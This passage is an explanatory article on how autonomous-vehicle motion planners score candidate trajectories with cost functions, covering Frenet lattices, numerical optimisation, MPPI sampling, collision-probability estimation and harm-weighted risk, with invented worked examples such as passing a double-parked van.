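# Cost functions in motion planning for autonomous vehicles: collision risk, traffic law and route

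## What a motion planner does and what its cost function is for

A motion planner is the part of an autonomous vehicle's software that calculates how the vehicle will move over the next few seconds. It outputs a trajectory, which is a path along the road with the time at which the vehicle reaches each point. Many planners generate a set of candidate trajectories, score each one with a formula called the cost function, and send the candidate with the lowest cost to the steering and brakes. The cost function adds up separate terms for things such as collision risk, the speed limit, lane edges, passenger comfort and progress along the route. Where engineers write these terms by hand, their choice of terms and weights determines much of what looks like the car's judgement.

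### One planning cycle

In an ordinary traffic scene, the ego vehicle (the vehicle whose motion the planner controls) is driving at 50 km/h along a street with one lane in each direction, where traffic keeps to the right. Eighty metres ahead, a delivery van has stopped with two wheels on the kerb and is blocking part of the lane. A car is approaching from the other direction, still some distance away.

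The software first uses sensor data to locate the ego vehicle on its map and detect the van and the oncoming car. A prediction module then estimates where the other road users will be over the next few seconds. At Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, these predictions typically reach about eight seconds ahead, and the software recalculates them every tenth of a second, according to Amazon Science. A vehicle moving at 50 km/h travels about 110 metres in eight seconds.

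Planning usually has three levels, which *Automated and Connected Driving* (2024), a review of the field, calls mission, behavioural and motion planning. Mission planning finds a route through the road network to the destination. Behavioural planning decides how to act in the current traffic situation under the rules that apply, such as whether to wait behind a van or go round it. Motion planning produces the trajectory, which the *Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes as the vehicle's expected speed, heading and position over a short horizon. A feedback controller then compares the actual speed and steering angle with the planned ones and keeps correcting the difference.

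The second and third levels can overlap. If some candidates stop behind the van and others pass it, the cost function determines the manoeuvre as well as the exact path.

A planner's planning horizon is the few seconds over which it generates and scores candidates. Boss, Carnegie Mellon University's entry in a 2007 race for driverless cars, planned no more than 30 metres ahead, which is about two seconds at 50 km/h and one second at 100 km/h. Gu, Dolan and Lee, in *On-Road Trajectory Planning for General Autonomous Driving with Enhanced Tunability*, judged this good enough for low speeds in a simplified setting but too short for real urban roads and highways. Their own planner looks up to 200 metres ahead when it plans a swerve.

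No vehicle follows such a plan to its end. *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora, 2026) tests a planner in simulation. The vehicle carries out only the first control action of each plan, and then the planner starts again from the new situation. This lets the vehicle cope with wrong predictions. If the oncoming car speeds up, for example, the next plan takes that into account. Replanning does not fix a badly designed cost function, however, because the same formula will favour the same kind of motion a tenth of a second later.

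### Reference path and Frenet coordinates

To score how well a candidate keeps its lane, the planner measures from a reference path, usually the centre of the lane, which the vehicle would follow if nothing were in the way. (Gu and colleagues first smooth the centre line a little, since a path with gentler bends is more comfortable and easier to control.) The planner then describes each position by its distance along the reference path and its sideways offset from it. These two numbers are called Frenet coordinates, and they are convenient because "half a metre left of the lane centre" means the same on a curve as on a straight.

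Suppose the lane is 3.5 metres wide, so that its edges lie 1.75 metres to either side of the reference path. The van's left side comes to within 0.4 metres of the path, from the right. The ego vehicle is 1.9 metres wide. Three of the candidates might be these:

- stop behind the van;
- shift 0.8 metres to the left, which keeps the vehicle just inside its lane and leaves a gap of 25 centimetres to the van;
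- shift 1.5 metres to the left, which leaves 95 centimetres but takes the vehicle 70 centimetres over the centre line, towards the oncoming car.

A human driver could defend the first or the third, depending on how far away the other car is, but few would defend the second. The cost function has to express a similar preference numerically.

### How the cost function works

*Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, a chapter in the German volume *Autonomes Fahren*, builds a cost function up from a single term. Let the only aim be to steer along a desired path. Choose N moments over the horizon, predict the error e(i) between the vehicle's path and the desired one at each moment, square the errors and add them:

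J = w₁ Σ e(i)²

The steering command that makes J smallest holds the path tightly, often by means of rapid steering movements, which make the ride less smooth and wear out the actuators. So the chapter adds a second term, which charges for every change in the steering angle δ from one time step to the next:

J = w₁ Σ e(i)² + w₂ Σ (δ(j+1) − δ(j))²

Increasing w₂ makes the vehicle steer more gently but drift somewhat further from the path. Decreasing it has the opposite effect, and neither setting is inherently correct.

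Planners for real traffic extend the same sum to more aims:

J = w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + … + wₙCₙ

J is the total cost of one candidate, and lower is better. Each C is a cost term, which measures something the engineers want to keep low over the whole candidate, such as collision risk, distance over the lane line, harsh braking or lost time. Each w is a weight, which sets how much its term counts relative to the others, and n is the number of terms. In the planner of Martinez-Baselga and colleagues, the terms cover sideways deviation from the reference path, deviation from a desired speed, steering angle, control effort (acceleration and the rate of steering) and the probability of a collision.

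The weights also convert the terms to a common scale. One term is in metres, another is in metres per second squared, and a third is a probability, so adding them makes sense only after this conversion. Every set of weights therefore implies trade-offs, such as how many centimetres over the centre line are worth a given reduction in collision risk, whether or not the engineers considered that trade-off explicitly.

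This example returns to the van and uses invented numbers. Each term ranges from 0 to 1, and risk means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do.

| Candidate | Risk (weight 10) | Lane departure (weight 3) | Discomfort (weight 1) | Delay (weight 4) | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop behind the van | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 4.3 |
| Squeeze past inside the lane | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.5 |
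| Cross the centre line | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 3.4 |

The vehicle crosses the line. If the oncoming car is closer in a later cycle and the risk of crossing has risen to 0.2, crossing has a cost of 4.4 and the vehicle stops instead. This is sensible behaviour, and nobody had to write a rule for it. But the result depends just as much on the weights. If the weight on lane departure in the original table is raised from 3 to 5, crossing has a cost of 4.6, and the vehicle waits behind the van even though the road is clear enough to pass. If that weight stays at 3 and the weight on risk is halved, the squeeze has the lowest cost, at 2.5. Each of the three candidates has the lowest cost under some set of weights that would look reasonable.

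Everything in the table is a soft constraint, so breaking it adds a cost that a large enough reduction in other costs can outweigh. Breaking a hard constraint removes the candidate from the comparison. A hard minimum gap of 50 centimetres would rule out the squeeze whatever the weights. If the engineers also made the centre line a hard constraint, the vehicle would wait behind the van until the van drove off.

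Gu and colleagues treat obstacles as a hard constraint, giving a safe candidate a cost of zero and an unsafe one a cost of infinity. Engineers then don't have to decide how quickly the penalty should fall off with distance. But sometimes no candidate is safe, and for that case Gu and colleagues call for a separate emergency planner, which their paper does not supply. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues use a soft constraint that works like a limit in normal driving. Their risk term depends on the probability of a collision but not on the harm it would cause. It grows with that probability and jumps by a very large fixed amount once the probability passes a threshold, which they set at 0.05. If every candidate is above the threshold, the planner can still return one.

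### Why engineers use a cost at all

A planner could do without weights. Boss generated trajectories shifted to the left and right of the lane centre and took the collision-free one closest to the centre. This rule has one hard constraint and one cost term, and it works well when the vehicle has only one aim besides avoiding collisions. Of the two ways of passing the van, however, a planner using this rule would choose to squeeze past, because a 25-centimetre gap is not a collision and that path stays nearer the centre.

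Usually dozens or thousands of motions are physically possible, and many of them are acceptable, but the aims conflict. Passing with a wider gap takes the car further into the oncoming lane, and a gentler stop has to begin earlier. Gu and colleagues give 16,000 as the maximum number of path segments their swerve planner has to evaluate, and no engineer can write a rule for each. A weighted sum ranks them all quickly and leaves a record of which term decided the choice.

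Developers who have given up the approach concede that last advantage. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, who said that the company's older modular software was "so much easier to debug". He complained that "codifying human values was really difficult", and Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports his view that a network can learn subtle value judgements from driving. Elluswamy is defending his own company's product, but the difficulty is real, whatever the merits of Tesla's solution. Gu and colleagues, who designed costs by hand and had General Motors' support, made much the same complaint about earlier planners. The terms had no common measure, and weights tuned for one scenario tended to fit only that scenario. One such planner needed a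 higher-level module to switch between sets of costs.

### From robot arms to robotaxis

Motion planning is older than self-driving cars. Roboticists posed it as a geometry problem, the "piano mover's problem", which is to find a sequence of positions that takes an object from start to goal without touching anything. One family of methods treated the robot as a particle that the goal attracts and obstacles repel, which is already a sum of competing terms. Roads make the search easier because the lane shows roughly where to look. In 2007 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, held its Urban Challenge, and all six vehicles that finished used the three levels of route, behaviour and motion. Later planners replaced Boss's short look-ahead with lattices, which are grids of possible positions, times and speeds that reach much further down the road. With lattices, engineers began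 to rank very large numbers of candidates by one weighted sum. More recently, engineers have turned to learned planners, which choose a trajectory using a model trained on driving data or by trial and error in simulation.

### Where deployed vehicles still use explicit costs

Developers publish very little about how their planners score options, so it is hard to tell how much of the hand-designed approach remains in vehicles on public roads.

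The clearest account comes from Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks. Bagnell (2024), in *AI Alignment*, describes a system in which one part proposes many possible behaviours and another "costs" or ranks them, many times per second. The system therefore chooses a behaviour using an explicit cost function. Aurora learns most of this function from expert human driving, by looking for the one that makes the human drivers' choices most probable. Engineers then add "invariants", such as never leaving the roadway, mainly for rare events like wrong-way traffic on an interstate, where human examples are scarce or poor. Aurora may have changed the system since the post was published in July 2024. An undated Motional article on the company's move away from a rule-based planner also describes a generator and a ranker, both of which draw on what a prediction network has learned.

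In some other systems, the hand-written part now checks the trajectory instead of choosing it. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a generative model that produces trajectories and a separate onboard layer that verifies them. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that this layer tests every proposed trajectory against hard physical constraints and traffic laws. The company also describes the layer as AI-based, so even the check may be only partly hand-written. Waymo uses rewards and penalties to train its driver in simulation. A reward is a cost with the sign reversed, but a reward used in training need not run in the car. Torc, another truck developer, surrounds its learned modules with hand-coded rules. NVIDIA describes its software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA as an end-to-end AI system for driving, with a parallel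 "classical safety stack" as a guardrail. A backup of this kind may contain a cost function, or it may only accept or reject trajectories; neither company specifies which in its description.

Zoox has disclosed less about its planner. *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026), the company's own account published by CleanTechnica, lists planning among five software functions and describes an independent collision check with its own perception and algorithms. It does not describe how the main planner ranks plans, so that planner could use a hand-designed cost, a learned one or none. Tesla has switched to an end-to-end network, and Understanding AI describes the British company Wayve as training a single model for the whole driving task. Neither description includes an obvious place for a hand-written sum of cost terms.

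None of these eight companies presents a hand-designed weighted sum as the main planner of a vehicle now on the road. What they publish is not evidence about other companies, such as Mobileye, Baidu or Nuro.

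## Generating candidate trajectories and choosing the cheapest

Unlike most developers of deployed vehicles, researchers have described complete planners in detail. Many of these planners follow a method, now called the Frenet lattice, that Werling, Kammel and colleagues (2010) set out in *Optimal Trajectory Generation for Dynamic Street Scenarios in a Frenet Frame*. The planner samples a limited number of end states a few seconds ahead and joins each one to the vehicle's present state with a smooth curve. The vehicle then follows the start of the lowest-cost curve that passes a set of checks. Other planners use similar costs but look for a low-cost trajectory by numerical optimisation, by searching a graph of distance against time, or by averaging thousands of random samples. Planners that use different methods can return different trajectories for the same scene, even when their cost terms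 are identical.

### The Frenet lattice, step by step

The method handles motion along the road and motion across it separately. For motion across the road, the planner pairs each of several final sideways offsets from the reference path with each of several durations. Each manoeuvre must end parallel to the reference path, with no sideways speed or acceleration. For motion along the road, the planner pairs end speeds with durations in the same way. *SPACeR* (2025) describes a Frenet planner whose standard configuration uses ten offsets, five speeds and three durations, giving 150 combinations. A faster variant uses 30.

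When the vehicle has to reach a particular place and not just a particular speed, the planner samples end positions around a target. If the vehicle is following another car, the target lies behind that car by a fixed distance plus a fixed time gap. In a merge, the target is the midpoint between two cars, and at a red light it is the stop line.

The planner next joins each end state to the present one. For sideways motion it knows the position, speed and acceleration at the start and requires particular values of all three at the end. That makes six conditions, and a fifth-degree polynomial has exactly six coefficients with which to meet them:

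d(t) = c₀ + c₁t + c₂t² + c₃t³ + c₄t⁴ + c₅t⁵

Here d is the sideways offset and t is time. Of all the curves that connect the two states in the given time, this one has the smallest total squared jerk. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and passengers feel it as a jolt. If the vehicle only has to reach a speed, its end position along the road is free, five conditions remain, and a fourth-degree polynomial is enough. (At walking pace a car can't move sideways without also moving forward, so there the planner makes the offset depend on distance travelled instead of time.)

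The original cost of a sideways curve has three terms:

C_lat = k_j ∫ jerk² dt + k_t T + k_d d₁²

T is the duration of the manoeuvre, d₁ is the offset at its end, and each k is a weight. The terms penalise discomfort, long duration and ending away from the reference path. The cost for keeping a desired speed has the same form, but replaces d₁² with the squared difference between the end speed and the desired speed. Huang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Trajectory Planning in Frenet Frame via Multi-Objective Optimization*, criticise an earlier planner that did not penalise distance from the centre line, because a car using it might not return to the centre after avoiding an obstacle.

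In an invented example, the vehicle is driving parallel to the reference path but 2 metres to its left. For a curve that starts and ends with no sideways speed or acceleration, the jerk integral is 720 D²/T⁵, where D is the sideways distance covered. Halving the duration therefore multiplies the jerk cost by 32. With k_j = 1, k_t = 2 and k_d = 5, a full return to the path has a cost of 94 if it takes two seconds, 17.9 in three, 10.8 in four and 10.9 in five. Returning only halfway in four seconds has a cost of 13.7. The four-second full return has the lowest cost, but with a slightly lower k_t the five-second return would.

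Before combining the two sets of curves, the planner drops any with too much acceleration. Werling and colleagues set these limits well inside what the car could physically do, which leaves a margin for the feedback controller. The planner then combines every surviving sideways curve with every surviving lengthwise one, drops combinations that bend more tightly than the car can turn, and gives the rest a total cost:

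C_total = k_lat C_lat + k_lon C_lon

This sum has no collision term. Werling and colleagues left out a penalty for driving close to obstacles, arguing that such penalties tend to need complicated tuning and cause unpredictable behaviour. Their planner checks only whether a candidate touches an obstacle's predicted position. To keep some distance, it adds a safety margin to each side of the car's outline and enlarges the outline slightly towards the end of the planning horizon. The planner therefore avoids planning a needlessly close pass several seconds ahead, but can still accept a narrower gap once the car is there.

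Later planners have reintroduced the penalty in various forms. The lattice planner in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) rejects colliding candidates and adds a cost to the rest for being close to other road users. One cautious variant in *SPACeR* has a collision penalty of 5,000. The order of the steps also varies. *SGTP* (2026), which concerns racing, ranks the candidates by cost, then takes the lowest-cost one that passes the boundary and collision checks. If the checks are pass-or-fail, either order selects the same candidate.

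The vehicle follows the start of the winning trajectory, then the planner runs again, which it did every 100 milliseconds in the tests on Junior, a Stanford research car. Each new plan starts from the point the old plan had reached, not from the car's measured position, so the path has no sudden corrections. The candidate trajectories also end at fixed clock times, so the remainder of the last winner is among the new candidates. Since the remainder of an optimal curve is itself optimal, the planner keeps to its plan until the scene changes. Planners that draw candidates from other families of curves lack this property and can pick a slightly different curve in each cycle. Werling and colleagues show that the car may then overshoot the lane centre.

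If several modes are active at once, such as keeping a speed and stopping for a light, the planner finds the lowest-cost candidate in each mode, then chooses among them by lowest initial jerk along the road rather than by cost. This resembles adaptive cruise control, where the most cautious of several controllers usually takes over.

Werling and colleagues drove the real car, Junior, without obstacles. They judged the highway scenario too risky for it, so they tested collision avoidance in simulation, with the behavioural layer switched off and a desired speed 5 m/s above that of the traffic. When k_lat and k_lon were about equal, the simulated car stayed behind the vehicle in front. When k_lat was much smaller, it overtook slower vehicles, and later in the run it drove in a way they call "reckless". Every trajectory in both runs had to pass the same collision check, which did not prevent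 the reckless driving.

### A double-parked van

In this invented example, a van has double-parked in the ego vehicle's lane, beside a solid centre line, and three candidate trajectories remain. One cost term is the probability of collision, which the planner gets from its predictions of other road users. This term does not account for the harm a collision would do.

| Candidate | Collision probability (weight 1000) | Seconds over the line (weight 2) | Metres of progress lost (weight 0.2) | Discomfort (weight 1) | Total |
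|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: wait | 0.0001 | 0 | 40 | 1 | 9.1 |
| B: cross the line | 0.002 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| C: squeeze past in lane | 0.02 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 24 |

The car waits, at a cost of 9.1, of which 8 comes from lost progress. Most of the cost of crossing comes from the line. If the engineers halve the line weight to 1, crossing costs 8 and the car goes round the van. If they leave the line weight at 2 and cut only the collision weight, from 1000 to 100, waiting costs 9.0, crossing 9.2 and squeezing past 6. The car then squeezes past, despite a one-in-fifty chance of a collision.

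Even with the original weights, one second over the line adds 2 to the cost, the same as a collision probability of 0.002. The planner would therefore accept an extra 1-in-500 chance of a crash to spend one second less over the line, which is an odd trade-off. It doesn't show in the car's behaviour in this scene because waiting is both legal and safe.

### Candidates the planner never sampled

The planner chooses the lowest-cost trajectory from the candidates it has generated, so it can miss a better one. Suppose the vehicle could pass the van as in B, but with two seconds over the line instead of three. That trajectory would cost 9, less than waiting. If no combination of sampled offset, speed and duration produces it, the car waits, and someone reading a log of the decision would find nothing wrong with the costs.

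In *Waypoints Matter*, Barbera, Artuñedo and Villagra (2026) measured the effect of end-point placement alone. They allowed their generator 4,000 candidates per planning request, kept the type of curve fixed, and varied only where along the next 60 metres of road the candidates could end. The test used five road maps, from a straight highway to a winding urban street, with about 9,000 starting states on each. With evenly spaced end points, an average of 400 to 711 of the 4,000 candidates were valid, depending on the spacing.

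Some starting states had no valid candidate. Summed over the five maps, there were 391 such states on average across the spacings tested, and 331 at the best spacing, 5.75 metres. Both figures are below one per cent of all starts, and they aren't failure rates for real driving, because the starting states included random errors in heading and curvature. Changing the cost function would not help in these cases, because it has no candidates to rank. Placing end points more densely in bends gave a small advantage on the roads with complicated geometry, but Barbera and colleagues found that spacing mattered more than placement strategy overall.

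A finer grid reduces the problem but requires more computation. Doubling the number of offsets, of speeds and of durations produces eight times as many combinations, and the planner has to check them all within a tenth of a second.

### Numerical optimisation

An optimiser starts from one trajectory, calculates which small changes would lower the cost, makes them, and repeats until no small change helps. Without a grid, the trajectory's end point can be anywhere, so the optimiser could find the two-second crossing that the lattice missed.

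Emam and Gerdts (2025), in *Safety-oriented Dynamic Path Planning for Automated Vehicles*, minimise this cost over a horizon of T seconds:

J = −α_s s(T) + ∫ (α_d d² + α_χ χ² + α₁u₁² + α₂u₂²) dt

Each α is a weight. The distance travelled by the end of the horizon, s(T), has a minus sign so that travelling further lowers the cost. The integral adds up penalties over time for the offset d from the reference path, the angle χ between the car's heading and the path, the rate u₁ at which the curvature changes, and the acceleration u₂. The road edges, the obstacles, a top speed and a limit on sideways acceleration are hard constraints.

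An optimiser that stops when no small change helps may have found only a local minimum. If an obstacle stands in the middle of the road, there is a best way past on the left and a best way past on the right, and every trajectory in between hits the obstacle. An optimiser that starts on the right will end on the right, even if the left has a much lower cost. In the van example, one that starts from a braking trajectory will refine the stop and may never reach the crossing.

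Look deals with this by running the optimiser from several starting guesses: the path itself, copies shifted to the left and right, and a braking profile. The planner then keeps the lowest-cost collision-free result. Emam and Gerdts's software fixes the side before the optimiser starts, by assigning each obstacle to the nearer road edge and treating it as a bulge in that edge, so only one side remains open. This makes the problem easier to solve, but the planner never uses the cost function to compare the two sides.

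An optimiser can also fail to return a trajectory in time. Emam and Gerdts first solve the problem without the obstacles, then narrow the permitted corridor in stages, using each solution as the starting point for the next. Meanwhile, a separate loop computes a fallback trajectory that stops the car if the main calculation overruns, in which case the weights no longer affect what the car does.

### Searching a distance-time graph

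Another approach fixes the path first, then chooses only the speed along it. Look describes a version from the 2018 planner of Baidu's Apollo driving software. The planner draws a grid with time on one axis and distance along the path on the other. Any speed profile is a line on this grid, and its slope is the speed. The planner blocks the cells where the ego vehicle would come too close to any road user's predicted position, then searches for the lowest-cost line through the remaining cells.

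A cyclist who will cross the path 30 metres ahead, between three and five seconds from now, appears as a blocked patch on the grid. On a line above the patch, the vehicle reaches the 30-metre point before the cyclist does, and on a line below it, the vehicle lets the cyclist go first. The search can compare both, so it does not get stuck on one side of the patch as an optimiser might. A slower car ahead blocks a long sloping band, and on the lowest-cost line below the band, the vehicle follows that car.

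This search can't change the path, however, so its cost function can't correct a poor path from the stage before. If the fixed path runs through the double-parked van, the only safe speed profile is to stop, whatever the weight on the centre line. If the path already goes round the van, the search can choose when to pull out but not how far. Emam and Gerdts point to a similar weakness in planners that search for a coarse path and then refine it by optimisation, since a poor coarse path can leave the optimiser with no feasible solution.

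### Averaging samples instead of choosing one

Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) generates samples at random and averages them. Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017), in *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, used it to drive a one-fifth-scale car aggressively round a dirt track for more than 1,700 laps in all. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues use MPPI for road driving in simulation.

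In each cycle, the planner takes the sequence of steering and throttle commands left over from the last cycle and adds random disturbances to it to produce a large number of variants. It simulates the motion that each variant would cause and calculates its cost S. Each variant k then gets a share in the average:

share_k = exp(−(S_k − S_min)/λ) / Σ exp(−(S_j − S_min)/λ)

The sum runs over all variants j. Subtracting the lowest cost, S_min, doesn't change the shares, but it prevents the exponentials from all rounding to zero. The planner averages the commands, weighted by these shares, then smooths the result and sends the first command to the car.

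The temperature λ determines how strongly the average favours low-cost samples. As λ approaches zero, MPPI simply selects the lowest-cost sample, while a very large λ gives all samples about equal weight. If the three candidates for the van were the samples, then at λ = 1 waiting would have a weight of 87 per cent and crossing 13 per cent. At λ = 10 the weights would be 49 per cent for waiting, 40 for crossing and 11 for squeezing past. The averaged commands would then brake about half as hard as a stop needs and steer less than half as far as a crossing needs, which could take the car into the back of the van.

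Real MPPI uses far more than three samples, and they normally cluster around one plan, so their average is usually close to something sensible. Averaging can fail when the good samples fall into separate groups. *Generalized Model Predictive Path Integral Control as Expectation–Maximization* (2026) reports a test of this with a simulated car among obstacles. The samples split into those passing on the left and those passing on the right, and standard MPPI averaged the two and kept the car heading straight for the obstacle. A version that kept two separate groups of samples represented both routes around it. *Unified Generation-Refinement Planning* (2025) describes the same failure. Its method takes several of the lowest-cost candidates from a learned generator, refines each with its own MPPI run, and executes the lowest-cost result.

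Lowering the temperature does not fully solve the problem. *Information-Theoretic Adaptive Cooling for Deterministic MPPI via Entropy Feedback* (2026) notes that lowering it too aggressively makes the shares extremely uneven. Williams and colleagues found that when most samples have a share near zero, the plan oscillates between solutions.

MPPI needs only the value of the cost, not its slope, so engineers can use cost terms with sudden jumps, such as the risk term of Martinez-Baselga and colleagues. An optimiser that follows slopes gets no guidance from a jump. However, MPPI requires a lot of computation. Williams and colleagues calculate that sampling 1,200 trajectories of 2.5 seconds each, 40 times a second, requires about 4.8 million evaluations of the vehicle model every second, which they run on a graphics processor.

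In theory, the average over all possible samples is globally optimal by the method's own definition of optimal. With a finite number of samples, the planner misses any low-cost manoeuvre that no sample reaches, and behaves as if it were stuck in a local minimum. Williams and colleagues reserve just under one per cent of the samples for commands that ignore the previous plan, so that the car can recover when a strong disturbance has made that plan useless.

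### Beyond the planning horizon

Any planner, whatever its search method, counts only the costs within its horizon. Werling and colleagues used a three-second horizon in their highway simulation and stated that their method was not meant to take over long-term decisions from the behavioural layer.

The double-parked van shows why. Waiting has a cost of 9.1 because the car loses 40 metres of progress within the horizon. If the van stays for twenty minutes, a planner that runs every tenth of a second makes the same comparison 12,000 times and chooses to wait each time, because the cost doesn't include the time already spent waiting. To get the car moving, engineers would have to add a term that grows with that time, or let the behavioural layer change the reference path or the weights.

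A short horizon can also give a dangerous plan a low cost, because the trajectory may end just before the hazard. *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026) sums cost terms for lane position, boundaries and speed over the whole horizon, then rewards progress once, at the end. This reward favours the candidate that gets furthest, even if a stationary queue lies 20 metres beyond its endpoint. The other terms have to prevent the car from reaching that point too fast.

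Some planners test the end of the plan separately. The dynamic window approach, an older method that Look also implements, calculates the curve for each combination of speed and turning rate the car can reach in the next half second. The planner discards curves that leave too little room to brake for an obstacle and compares the rest by heading, clearance and speed. Emam and Gerdts describe earlier work that goes further and looks for "invariably safe" states, which its developers extended to an unlimited time horizon. Requiring a plan to end in such a state gives the car a safe way to continue if the next cycle finds no good candidate. That work relies on manoeuvres within and between lanes, so it is harder to apply in a car park or a yard without lanes.

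## Estimating collision risk and deciding whose risk counts

The collision probabilities in the van examples were invented. A real planner has to calculate these probabilities for every candidate in every cycle, from predictions that may be wrong. Engineers also have to decide whose injuries the risk term covers, because a crash that hardly jolts the ego vehicle's passengers can kill a cyclist.

### Distance and time to collision

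The simplest proxy for risk is distance, as in the proximity cost of Look's lattice planner. A distance penalty needs no probabilities, but it can assign the same cost to situations with very different risks. Two cars in neighbouring lanes can travel side by side a metre apart with little danger, whereas a pedestrian a metre from a car's path may be about to step into it.

Time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, partly accounts for motion. If the ego vehicle is doing 50 km/h, 20 metres behind a car doing 36 km/h, the time to collision is about five seconds. But if both cars are doing 50 km/h with 4 metres between them, the gap isn't closing and the time to collision is infinite. The ego vehicle covers those 4 metres in 0.3 seconds, so it would almost certainly hit the car in front if that car braked hard.

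Both measures treat predicted positions as exact. Neither accounts for how severe a crash would be, so being two seconds from a lorry gets the same penalty as being two seconds from a bicycle.

### Collision probability

A prediction module can express its uncertainty as a probability density p(y), which is high where the other road user is likely to be and low elsewhere. For the same moment, the planner knows where a candidate would put the ego vehicle. Around that position lies a region R, made up of all the positions of the other road user's centre at which the two bodies would overlap. If both bodies were circles, R would be a circle whose radius is the sum of the two radii. The probability of a collision at that moment is the part of the density that falls inside R:

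P = ∫_R p(y) dy

Martinez-Baselga and colleagues calculate this for each road user at each time step, and represent each body as a set of overlapping circles. The number of circles matters. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Probability Estimation for Optimization-based Vehicular Motion Planning*, give the smallest radius with which N equal circles can cover a vehicle of length l and width w:

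r = √((l/2N)² + w²/4)

A single circle needs a radius of 2.44 metres to cover a car 4.5 metres long and 1.9 metres wide. The planner would then treat the car as 4.9 metres wide, which is wider than most lanes. With three circles, the radius falls to 1.21 metres and the planner treats the car as only half a metre wider than it is. Because the circles cover the whole car, the calculated probability can be too high but not too low, provided the density is right. Tolksdorf and colleagues also treat the other vehicle's heading as uncertain, which many earlier methods did not. This matters for a long vehicle that may be turning, because its heading determines where its corners are.

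The alternative is to draw random positions from the density and count how many overlap the ego vehicle. This works for any shape, and Martinez-Baselga and colleagues do it on parallel hardware. But the estimate is noisy. If the true probability is 0.001 and the planner draws 1,000 samples, there is a 37 per cent chance that none collides and the estimate is zero. Tolksdorf and colleagues point out that the noise can also disrupt optimisation, because a trajectory that meets a limit on collision probability in one calculation may exceed it in the next.

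To combine several road users, the planner multiplies the probabilities of missing each one and subtracts the result from 1:

P_joint = 1 − Π (1 − P_a)

Here P_a is the collision probability for road user a. The formula assumes that road users move independently of each other at any given moment, but four children at a kerb don't. If each has a collision probability of 0.02, the formula gives 0.078, but if they always cross together the true combined probability is 0.02. When the separate probabilities are small, the formula can only slightly underestimate the risk, because its result is already close to their sum, here 0.08, and the true combined probability can't exceed that sum. So the independence assumption mostly makes a planner too cautious around groups.

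This joint probability goes into the risk term of Martinez-Baselga and colleagues, with its jump at 0.05:

C_risk = w_soft P_joint + w_hard · [1 if P_joint > 0.05, otherwise 0]

The first part still ranks candidates below the threshold. In their system, a passenger's request can change w_soft but not w_hard. Because the threshold applies to the joint probability, a candidate can exceed it even if the collision probability for each road user is below it. For example, probabilities of 0.02 for a pedestrian, 0.01 for a cyclist and 0.03 for an oncoming car give a joint probability of 0.059.

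### Harm

Collision probability does not measure how badly someone would be hurt, which depends on whether the car would hit a pedestrian at 10 km/h or at 60 km/h, for example. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) multiply the probability by an estimate of harm. Their planner samples candidate trajectories in Frenet coordinates, as Werling and colleagues' planner does, and calculates a separate risk for each road user.

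The harm model starts from the change in speed that a crash would impose on a person or vehicle A when it collides with B:

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) · √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

The masses are m_A and m_B, the speeds v_A and v_B, and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. The square root is the speed of one body relative to the other. The fraction in front of it divides the shock unequally, so the lighter body undergoes the larger change. A logistic curve, which rises from near 0 to near 1 in an S shape, then converts the change in speed to harm:

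H = 1 / (1 + exp(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the coefficients to crash records from the US road safety agency NHTSA, with one curve for people in vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists. The term c_area depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. H corresponds to the probability of at least a serious injury (level 3 or higher on a standard medical scale). Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately left out property damage and personal characteristics such as age and sex, and they declined to rank death against lifelong disability. Leaving out age makes the estimates less accurate, since the same impact injures an eighty-year-old more badly than a twenty-year-old.

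An example shows what the harm factor changes. A 1,500-kilogram car is about to pass a 75-kilogram pedestrian who is walking towards the road at 5 km/h. The pedestrian's predicted position when the car is alongside is 2.5 metres to the side of the car's centre line, with a standard deviation of 0.6 metres. The car's half-width is 0.95 metres and the pedestrian's radius is 0.3 metres, so they collide if the sideways distance between their centres is less than 1.25 metres. If the predicted position is normally distributed, the collision probability is 0.019. Moving the car half a metre further away reduces it to 0.0018.

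At 50 km/h, a collision would change the pedestrian's speed by 48 km/h and the car's by 2.4 km/h. With invented coefficients for the pedestrian (c₀ = 5, c₁ = 0.1 per km/h, c_area = 0), the harm to the pedestrian is 0.45. At 30 km/h, the pedestrian's speed changes by 29 km/h and the harm is 0.11.

| Candidate | Collision probability | Harm to pedestrian | Risk to pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same line, 50 km/h | 0.019 | 0.45 | 0.0083 |
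| Same line, 30 km/h | 0.019 | 0.11 | 0.0020 |
| Half a metre further away, 50 km/h | 0.0018 | 0.45 | 0.0008 |
| Half a metre further away, 30 km/h | 0.0018 | 0.11 | 0.0002 |

A planner that considers only probability gives the first two candidates the same risk cost, so in this case slowing down does not lower that cost. (On a real road, a slower car would also arrive later and could stop sooner, which would change the probability too.) Even the first candidate is well under the 0.05 threshold that Martinez-Baselga and colleagues use, so their planner would penalize it only through the soft part of the cost.

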